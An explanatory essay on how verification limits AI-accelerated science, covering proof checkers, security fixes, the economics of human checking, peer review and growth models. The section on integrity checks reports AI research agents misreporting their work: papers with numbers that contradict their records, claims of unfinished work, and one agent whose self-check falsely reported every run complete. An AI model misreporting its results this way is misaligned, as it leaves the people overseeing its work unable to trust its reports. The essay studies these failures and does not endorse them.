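Reorganizing lab work can speed up testing as much as robots can. Blekhman describes a startup called Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Much of the speed came from having its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance, and veterinarians on standby.

Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by how many tests can be run. He thinks testing more candidates may produce a slightly better drug, but not a breakthrough.

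Google DeepMind gives an example that supports him. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped, but neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to measure how much better the system's choices are. If they were consistently better, each discovery would take fewer tests. The drugs that worked on liver cells would still need to work in patients.

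### Deciding which ideas to test

When tests are scarce, someone has to decide how to allocate them. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to compare hypotheses by how much a test would reveal, how valuable the answer would be to society, and how expensive and feasible the test is. They also recommend starting with a computation, then running a small study, and only then running a full-scale test.

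Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and each stage removes most of the bad ones but also a few good ones.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates tested | Good ones among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $1 million |
| Small study | $50,000 | 100 | 8 | $5 million |
| Full-scale test | $5 million | 20 | 7 | $100 million |

If the full-scale test makes no mistakes, the laboratory finds seven good ideas for $106 million, or about $15 million each. Giving all 1,000 candidates a full-scale test would find all ten good ideas, but at $500 million each. Nearly all the money in the staged plan goes to the full-scale tests, so cheaper computation would save little. But if the small study were accurate enough to pass only ten candidates, including the same seven good ones, the total cost would fall to $56 million.

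Laboratories also waste tests by repeating failures that others have kept private. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which AI agents could buy access to such data, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes for the buyer. Suppose a firm is considering a $5 million test with a 20 percent chance of a success worth $30 million, for an expected profit of $1 million. A rival's records are equally likely to show that the idea has already failed or that its chance of success is really 40 percent. If the idea has failed, the firm skips the test. Otherwise, it runs the test and expects a profit of $7 million. Its expected profit with the records is therefore $3.5 million, so it should pay up to $2.5 million for them.

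The same records would be worth nothing to a firm that valued success at $10 million, because even a 40 percent chance would not justify the test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think fixed prices would work badly, but they admit that it is usually very hard to know in advance how much uncertainty a dataset will remove. A market would also tend to favor questions whose answers make money, so they want regulation and public funding to protect research that mainly benefits the public.

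### Why AI mathematics moved so fast

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative, with tests in mathematics and the search for better programs, where a computer can often check a candidate as soon as it appears. In those two fields, generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved results on problems that had been open for decades.

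One example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest possible network in which no point has more than a set number of links and any point can be reached from any other within a set number of steps. Finding a record network is hard, but a computer can check one by counting the links and steps. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records across 80 of these versions in roughly the first nine months of 2026. He cautions that older reports are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the increase.

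Checking a proof is more complicated, and mathematicians traditionally do it by reading. A proof checker is a program that does it instead. Lean, the best-known one, is a language for writing statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The proof then uses a rule of arithmetic to show that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2m, is 2(k + m). Since k + m is a whole number, the sum fits the definition.

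Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms or theorems that Lean has already checked. Other parts of Lean, or an AI system, can help write the proof, but as long as the kernel works correctly, their mistakes don't matter and nobody has to trust the proof's author.

This helps AI most when it can use the checker while it works, as OpenAI's agents did. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is about 1 in 23,000. If a checker catches each wrong step immediately, the agent can retry that step and will finish the proof after about 1,010 attempts at individual steps. This calculation ignores the strategy that real proofs also require, but it shows how a test that is easy to run can make a fairly reliable generator very reliable.

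OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, and the answer carried a million-dollar prize. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the speed can become infinite. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

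If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work in less than four days, which would take a single agent about a century. Tomašev and colleagues use this case to point out that even theoretical research can require a lot of capital. Finding the proof was the expensive part. Without a checker, people would have had to look for errors in the agents' work themselves.

Tests that are easy to run also improve the systems that generate ideas. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI has advanced fastest where checks are easy and automatic, partly because developers can use the results to train it. AI is therefore good at mathematics partly because mathematical work is easy to check.

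### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what was intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by default 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may mean something else. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof that every number both above 5 and below 3 is prime, since there are no such numbers.

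Even a correct result may be narrower than people think. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A stronger proof, without any outside force, came only in November, from Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who relied heavily on AI. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). A proof checker also can't be used to determine who deserves credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

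Software has the same problem with statements. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

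The new proofs cover particular properties under particular conditions. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they do one thing at a time and the input is no larger than a set size. It does not show that the library gives the right answers. Anyone relying on the proof has to read its conditions and decide whether they match how the software will run. This is much less work than checking the proof, but it requires knowing the software.

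A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. Tao thinks verifying and digesting results is now the bottleneck in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who spent two weeks studying each manuscript would need about 28 years to read them all. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but the others may contain errors.

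Thang Luong of Google DeepMind calls the problem "proof indigestion". It matters because mathematicians often learn more from a proof's method than from its result, and can use the method on other problems. However, AI systems could keep combining checked theorems that no person has studied, so mathematics might not slow down even if people fell behind in understanding it. People would still want to decide which questions are worth pursuing, and a proof checker can't help them do that.

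Cao and Yang make a related distinction between ideas that take a long time to test and ideas that nobody yet knows how to judge. People know what would count as success for a new drug but have to wait years to find out whether it succeeds. There may at first be no way to judge a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, because its value depends on later theories and experiments that nobody could yet describe. Cheaper tests would help people evaluate the drug but not the concept.

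### Security flaws between discovery and repair

Security flaws in software fall between mathematics and medicine in how easily ideas can be tested. AI can search code for flaws quickly, and some flaws are easy to confirm. For example, if a program is supposed to read any image file safely, an AI system can build a file that crashes it, and anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program on that file.

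Fixing the flaw takes more work. The program's maintainers, who may be volunteers, have to find the cause and change the code without breaking other software that depends on it. Then they have to release the new version, and users have to install it.

Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws on the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had been fixed according to the list. The low share doesn't prove that maintainers are overwhelmed, because some reports may have been recent, some flaws may be too minor to deserve quick attention, and the list may not include every fix.

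Still, the numbers show why confirming a flaw is different from fixing it. If maintainers are already fixing as many flaws as they can, confirming more only adds to the backlog, as extra candidates did in the two-stage pipeline. But here the bottleneck is fixing flaws rather than evaluating them, because people already know the flaws are real.

Software maintainers vary greatly in how many flaws they can fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026), which a volunteer who maintains a popular library can't do. AI can write repairs too, as Claude did for some of the 123 libraries, but a maintainer then has to decide whether to accept code that someone else's AI wrote. An unfixed flaw is more dangerous than an untested hypothesis, because an attacker who finds the flaw can use it.

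## Verification by people and the limits of review

A maintainer who receives an AI-written repair still has to decide whether to rely on it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such decisions will limit the whole economy as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), because AI's work is getting cheaper much faster than the human time needed to check it.

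### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In their model, every task has two costs. One is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

Difficulty is roughly how much information the task requires, and knowledge includes a firm's private data as well as what is public. If computing power doubles and knowledge grows by half, the cost falls to a third.

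The other is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. It can be milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. The formula counts all of this time as if the expert were working, because someone is liable for any undetected error until the result is known.

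Experienced people can often judge work sooner, but they also earn more. Suppose a novice takes ten hours to check a piece of work, and an expert with four times the experience takes two and a half. At $50 an hour, the novice's check costs $500. The expert's costs $375 at $150 an hour, but $625 at $250 an hour. If demand for checking raises experts' pay faster than their experience grows, checking becomes more expensive.

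AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People can afford to verify the result when doing so costs less than some budget, which depends on what the task is worth. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it more cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
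| People do it more cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Code that has to pass a set of tests would fall in the safe industrial zone. A 30-year pension plan may fall in the runaway risk zone, because AI can write one in seconds but decades pass before anyone knows how good it was. Fixing a leaking pipe belongs in the human artisan zone, since few robots can do it but anyone can see whether the pipe still leaks. Choosing a young scientist to lead a new laboratory may belong in the pure tacit zone.

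Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone the verifiable share. They define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. This gap can be small even when the runaway risk zone is large. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60 percent of tasks, people can afford to check 60 percent, and 40 percent meet both conditions. The gap is zero, but the 20 percent of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can't afford to check are in the runaway risk zone.

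Only checked AI labor adds to output in the model:

measurable work = human hours + verifiable share × AI labor

This assumption is harsh, since plenty of unchecked work is correct and useful. Catalini and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion than their equations support. They write that verification strictly caps the value AI can create, but their production function combines measurable work with human steering and checking at an elasticity of substitution of one, so more AI labor always adds something. If the two inputs have equal weight and AI does nearly all the measurable work, a hundred times as much AI labor multiplies their combined contribution by about ten, without any extra human checking.

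### Why firms skip the check

A firm may profit from using unchecked work even when the work does more harm than good overall. Suppose a piece of AI-written software earns a firm $1,000, and a reliable check costs $400. One unchecked piece in 50 has a flaw that does $100,000 of damage. The firm bears $10,000 of that, and its customers bear the rest. An unchecked piece then does $2,000 of damage on average, which is more than it earns, but the firm bears only $200 of it and so makes more money by skipping the check.

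| | Firm's expected profit | Expected damage to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Without the check | $800 | $1,800 | −$1,000 |

The firm gains $200 by skipping the check and costs its customers $1,800. Catalini and colleagues call such hidden damage a "Trojan Horse" externality (a cost that falls on someone outside the decision). They want liability rules that make firms pay for the damage they cause. Full liability would turn the firm's $800 profit into a $1,000 loss, so it would pay for the check. Liability works less well if nobody can trace the damage to the software, or if the firm goes bankrupt before paying.

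Automation may also reduce the number of people who can check its output. Experts learn by doing routine work, which is the work firms automate first. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, who each train for ten years and then work as experts for 30. About 33 retire each year and 33 trainees replace them. If firms start taking on half as many trainees, the number of experts stays the same for ten years while the existing trainees finish. It then falls by about 17 a year until it reaches 500. Once firms notice a shortage, they need at least ten years to train more experts.

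Some early evidence suggests that firms are hiring fewer juniors. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that employment fell by around 16 percent among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, a figure from research that Catalini and colleagues cite. Senior experts add to the problem when they record their know-how as training data for the systems that will replace them. Firms could pay people to practice on simulated cases, as law students do in mock trials, but such training used to come free with the work.

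### Whether human checking can get cheaper

Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of verification to stay high because human time is limited and experience builds up slowly. This is partly true by definition, because once a computer can run a check, such as a software test, they count it as execution rather than human verification. Human verification then includes only the checks that nobody has automated yet, which could be a large or small share of all checking.

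Checking can also get easier under the formula that Catalini and colleagues use. A faster test shortens feedback time, and a tool that points an expert to likely errors works like extra experience. They recommend investing in such tools, so they don't regard the limit on review as fixed.

People can also check a sample. If 5 percent of a system's outputs are flawed, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one flawed output, whether the system produced ten thousand or ten million. The firm can learn from the sample that the system produces flawed outputs, but most of them will stay in use, which may be acceptable for product descriptions but not for drug doses.

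We should therefore measure how much the effort of checking can be reduced. Scientific publishing is a good place to do this because it relies heavily on volunteers to check other people's work, and AI now writes papers, reviews them and reruns their experiments.

### Peer review under load

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. That is an increase of about 45 percent a year. If each paper gets three reviews and each review takes four hours, the 2026 submissions required about 235,000 hours of reviewing, or nearly 120 years of full-time work.

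Growth in the number of researchers does not necessarily overwhelm peer review, because authors are also reviewers. If every researcher writes one paper a year and each paper needs three reviews, each researcher has to write three reviews a year, however large the field gets. AI adds to this load when it raises the number of papers per person. If researchers use it to write three papers a year, each has to write nine reviews. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't.

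Reviewers can use AI too. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of reviews at recent AI conferences. He expects an arms race in which AI helps authors make papers look good and helps reviewers screen them, with little gain in reliability. But he notes that submissions were already growing several-fold and reviewers often disagreed before language models arrived.

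Published papers contain more mistakes than they used to. Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from three publication venues. At one venue, the NeurIPS conference, the average number of errors flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the increase, but the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Possible causes include authors rushing to meet deadlines and reviewers having too much work.

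In July 2026 H. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, published an editorial arguing that AI is making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. 虎嗅网's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026) translates it into Chinese and includes a reply by Zhao Bin of Fudan University. Thorp reports that submissions to *Science* and other journals are rising, and that more of them contain errors made by AI. Software can detect invented references or altered images, but it still misses some errors, and someone has to interpret each automated report, contact the authors and decide what to do.

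Zhao replies that Thorp is mistaking temporary problems for a permanent decline. He blames the pressure to publish, which produced bad papers long before AI, and says that any fair assessment should include the research time AI saves. He also complains that the editorial contains no figures on rejections, false alarms or editors' time. This criticism is reasonable, although Zhao has no such figures either.

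Both could be right about costs. Suppose an editor used to find one error in ten hours of reading. An AI tool now flags six possible errors in a paper, five of them real, and the editor spends 20 minutes checking each. The time needed to find a real error has fallen from ten hours to 24 minutes. But checking the flags takes two hours per paper, and if the journal used to publish most papers without looking for such errors, its total costs go up.

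### Integrity checks on papers written by AI

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do research that scientists would trust. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents then attempted every project. The agents knew the conditions, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times.

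An AI judge built on GPT-6 Astra compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and records. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers, the description did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. (Many papers had more than one of these defects.)

A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but 104 papers would still have failed under a looser standard that required passing only 90 percent of the items. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. If newer models keep improving, the problem may shrink quickly.

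Agents can have a high failure rate without having invented most of their results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else. One agent, for example, credited its own method with an accuracy score that the baseline method had achieved. The other six had no source in the files, though some may have been correct calculations that the agent never saved. Small errors of description were also common, such as reporting ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

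Misplaced numbers can mislead readers as badly as invented ones, and they are harder to catch. A program that only checked whether each number appears in the files would accept about nine in ten unsupported numbers.

Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 attempts and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them off the list it used to launch the runs. It then wrote a program that used the same list to check that every run had finished. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept relying on that result in later reviews.

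The agents took 1,943 hours to produce the papers, and the judge took 63 hours to evaluate them, about 28 minutes each. However, this speed depended on the scientists' earlier work. They had explained what would count as success in each project and made 112 edits to the instructions and marking criteria that an AI had drafted. Few journals have comparable guidance for judging a paper when it arrives.

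### AI audits of papers written by people

Other audits have used AI to check human research. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7 percent of 23,918 submissions. SAI's agents downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the papers. The agents completed 105 full reproductions, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). They confirmed more than 40 percent of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80 percent in only eight.

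程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in ten reached the higher mark. Many of the failures had innocent causes, such as missing files or outdated software. Four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can reproduce them. Other failures were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31 percent.

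This kind of checking saves people's time but is still expensive. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing a paper at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. At $8,900 each, reproducing every ICML submission would cost about $213 million.

A public challenge covered far more papers at a much lower cost. According to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), volunteers had their coding agents try to reproduce ICML papers, and the first 750 to apply received $20 each in computing credit. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23 percent, and it counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. But many of the tests were smaller than the originals, and independent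 teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so someone would have to work out which team was right.

Comparing a paper with its code takes less work than rerunning everything. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an AI system to make this comparison and tried it on 100 papers. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent of them wrong and 10 percent either wrong or trivial. Each finding pointed to specific places in the paper and the code, so the researchers could check it without studying the whole program. This is the strongest evidence here that AI can reduce the work of human verification, because few reviewers would otherwise have examined the code at all.

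However, these figures do not show how many errors the system missed. Bianchi and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake for their GPT-5 checker. People confirmed 263 of the 316 errors it flagged in 60 papers, or 83 percent. To see what it missed, the team planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60 percent of them. If these rates hold across the whole collection, the 4.66 errors flagged per paper imply about 6.5 real ones:

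4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

Most of the errors were minor, but a paper that passes an automated check may well contain errors. The checker flagged something in 99.2 percent of the papers, but about one flag in six was a false alarm. The guide *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* recommends using AI as a second reader and leaving judgment to people.

AI reviewers do worse when they have to rely on how a paper reads. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, warns that peer review is in crisis and that AI brings its own problems. In tests, AI reviewers scored agent-written papers about as highly as ordinary human submissions when they saw only the manuscript, but much lower when they could also see the code and logs. Human reviewers who read only the manuscript can make the same mistake.

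### When two checkers miss the same flaws

As with AI judges of distant combinations, a second checker helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each of two checkers misses 10 percent of flaws, both will miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but the full 10 percent if they have exactly the same blind spots. In general,

share missed by both = m² + k × m(1 − m)

where m is the share each checker misses and k is the correlation between their misses.

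| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent |
| 0.2 | 2.8 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent |

A mediocre second checker can be more useful than a good one if the good one tends to miss the same flaws as the first. If the first checker misses 10 percent of flaws, adding a second that independently misses 40 percent leaves 4 percent undetected. Adding one that misses only 10 percent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, leaves 5.5 percent.

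Fable 5's completion check is an extreme case, since any experiment missing from the launch list would also be missing from the check. Catalini and colleagues worry that companies will do something similar on a large scale if they use AI to check AI and become falsely confident when the two agree. This danger is real, and its size depends on how alike the checkers are.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested two checkers on the numbers in agent-written papers. One was a simple program that looked for each number in the agent's result files and accepted it only if the surrounding words also matched. The other was Claude Opus 5.5, which read the passage and the most likely sources. Of the 129 claims tested, 35 lacked proper support. The program wrongly accepted six of these and Claude wrongly accepted 11. One unsupported claim was accepted by both, compared with about two expected if their mistakes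 had been independent.

When both checkers accepted a claim, they were right 51 times out of 52. The sample is small, and the checkers were not fully independent, because the program chose the sources that Claude saw. Together they accepted only 51 of the 94 properly supported claims, so people would still have to check many correct numbers.

Agreement between AI judges is less reassuring when the standard is vague. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity check on 30 of the papers, using the same criteria as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra. Both judges rated papers by OpenAI's agents the most honest, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra was favoring its own company's models. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the number that pass depends on the judge.

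### Limits, fees, credit and better records

Limiting how many papers each author may submit is one way to bring submissions closer to what reviewers can handle. But a limit applies equally to careful and careless papers, and it is easy to get around. With a limit of three papers per author, a group of ten could submit 30 by putting only one name on each.

A submission fee would deter weak papers more selectively. Suppose publication is worth $2,000 to an author, and AI can write a paper with a 2 percent chance of acceptance for $10. Submitting it is worthwhile because the expected benefit is $40. A $100 fee would exceed that benefit, but not the $600 expected benefit of a paper with a 30 percent chance of acceptance. The drawback is that the fee would be a greater burden on a poor laboratory than on a rich one.

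A journal that charges authors only for the papers it publishes has a reason to accept bad ones, whereas a submission fee brings in the same money whether or not the paper is accepted. Lovén compares publication fees to the payments that credit-rating agencies received from the firms they rated before the financial crisis. He would rather have research funders pay for verification, with independent audits of the verifiers. A badge or certificate is not enough by itself. He cites a check of one journal issue in which only one in 14 articles with an open-data badge could be fully reproduced.

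More people would also check others' work if it helped their careers. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) makes a long-running reproducibility challenge an official part of the conference, so researchers can present work testing other people's claims. *Position* (2025) calls for a similar track for refutations and critiques, arguing that flawed papers waste the time of everyone who builds on them. Editors could also save time by scrutinizing papers less when their authors' earlier work has held up. But this would favor established researchers, and a good record from before an author started using AI may be a poor guide to their later papers.

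Better records look more promising because they make each check take less work. Authors could submit a file that links every number in a paper to the run that produced it. AI agents can create this file as they work, and a program can then check the links in seconds. Some agents already keep records that would make this easy. The strict program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built could trace 76 percent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent for each of the other agents.

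Lovén proposes publishing the level of checking that each paper has passed. AI would handle the lowest level, such as checking whether the numbers agree and the code runs as described. People would judge whether the results are sound and the question is worth asking. An accurate record of a badly designed experiment would pass the lowest level, so experts who can spot bad designs would still have to read the paper, but they would no longer have to find out where the numbers came from.

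## Takeoff speed in growth models with a bottleneck

If people can evaluate only a limited number of ideas, research will speed up by less than AI's output of ideas does. How much less depends on how far extra ideas can make up for scarce evaluation. Economists who model AI and growth make very different assumptions about this, and about how long a bottleneck lasts. As a result, some find explosive growth within six years, while others find that faster growth adds only 13 percent to incomes by 2060.

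### Research output with unlimited ideas

Let G be the amount of generation, E the amount of evaluation and R the research output they produce together, and set all three to 1 at the start. A standard way to combine two inputs is

R = (½G^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). (Both letters had other meanings in Tsur and Zemel's growth formula.) The two halves mean that, at the start, 1 percent more of either input raises output by half a percent.

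Suppose AI makes generation unlimited while evaluation stays at 1. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so G^ρ shrinks to zero as G grows. That leaves

R = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

Output can at most double when σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) and can rise at most 16-fold when σ = 0.8 (ρ = −0.25). When σ = 1, the formula becomes √(GE), and output has no ceiling at this or any higher σ.

| σ | Output with 10 times the generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
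|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Several earlier models are special cases of this formula. The two-stage pipeline with random choice has σ = 0. When σ = 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on generation, and it also matches the example of Weitzman's limit in which unlimited candidates raised the yield from 50 to 100. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of the research stages, which makes σ = 1 and explains why the bottlenecks in their model are so mild.

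Suppose takeoff requires ten years of research at today's pace. With unlimited idea generation and fixed evaluation, that research would still take at least five years at σ = 0.5, but could take as little as seven and a half months at σ = 0.8.

However, the ceiling on research output is proportional to evaluation capacity, E, so it limits the level of output but not its growth. If σ is 0.5 and AI takes over enough of the checking to double evaluation capacity every year, those ten years of research take just over two years instead of five. Evaluation can slow takeoff a great deal only if σ is well below one and evaluation is hard to automate.

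### When progress feeds on itself

In AI research, better AI provides more research labor, which produces better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the usual condition for this loop to accelerate, which is a return to research above one. The return to research is the number of times the supply of automated research labor doubles when research effort doubles once. If it is above one, each doubling of effort yields more than enough labor for the next doubling, and progress speeds up.

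This condition assumes that all research effort doubles. If only generation does, output rises by less, and the return has to be higher to make up for it. In the formula above, with evaluation fixed at 1, progress accelerates only while

return > 1 + G^((1−σ)/σ)

At the start G is 1, so the return must exceed 2. At σ = 1 this threshold stays at 2. At σ = 0.5 it rises to 11 after generation has grown tenfold and to 101 after a hundredfold increase. At σ = 0.8 it rises only to 2.8 and 4.2 for the same increases.

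In the knowledge production function, the return is λ/(1−φ). With λ = 1, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a return of about 5 for semiconductors, where chip density grew about 35 percent a year and research effort about 7 percent. For the whole economy they imply about one third. (Charles Jones cites a figure of 1/4 for 1−φ in semiconductors, which would give 4 instead of 5.) If AI research had a return of 5 and every improvement raised generation in proportion, then at σ = 0.5 progress would accelerate until generation had quadrupled, and at σ = 0.8 until it had grown 256-fold. At σ = 1 it would accelerate indefinitely. With the return for the whole economy, it would not accelerate in any of these cases.

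Past the threshold, the level of research keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows and the curve bends into an S. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that growth in other fields usually bends this way long before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows where the bend lies for automated AI research. Without an estimate of σ, a period of rapid acceleration is poor evidence that the acceleration will last, because in this model growth can accelerate at first even when σ is 0.5.

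### Weak links

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors take up more of it. A country that becomes a hundred times better at growing wheat does not become a hundred times richer, because people soon have enough wheat and spend their money on other things. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this observation to AI and conclude that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Research can also have steps that are essential and hard to improve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

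Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such steps weak links and work out how much they matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of all spending, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at one half, this gives the ceilings of 2 and 16 above. Jones and Tonetti apply it to the whole economy. Cognitive work that AI might do at a computer accounts for about a third of national income. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output to just under 1.2 times its present level at σ = 0.3, 1.5 times at σ = 0.5, and 3.4 times at σ = 0.75.

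*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies a similar approach to individual research fields. The gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs (roughly s), how productive it is at them (roughly G), and how strong the bottlenecks are (roughly σ). These can differ between fields such as cancer drugs and software.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based mainly on a large literature on how easily machines replace workers. One review of these studies argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper limit on σ because the estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, while σ measures only how well more of one task makes up for too little of another.

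They also look at spending on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computing's share of income rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have grown enormously. The fall is what we would expect if σ is below one, because an abundant input then becomes so cheap that total spending on it falls.

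Past growth also fits this account. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth. Machines would have kept improving at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would soon have limited growth. If research works the same way, handing some of the evaluation to AI should eventually do more for growth than further improvements in generating ideas.

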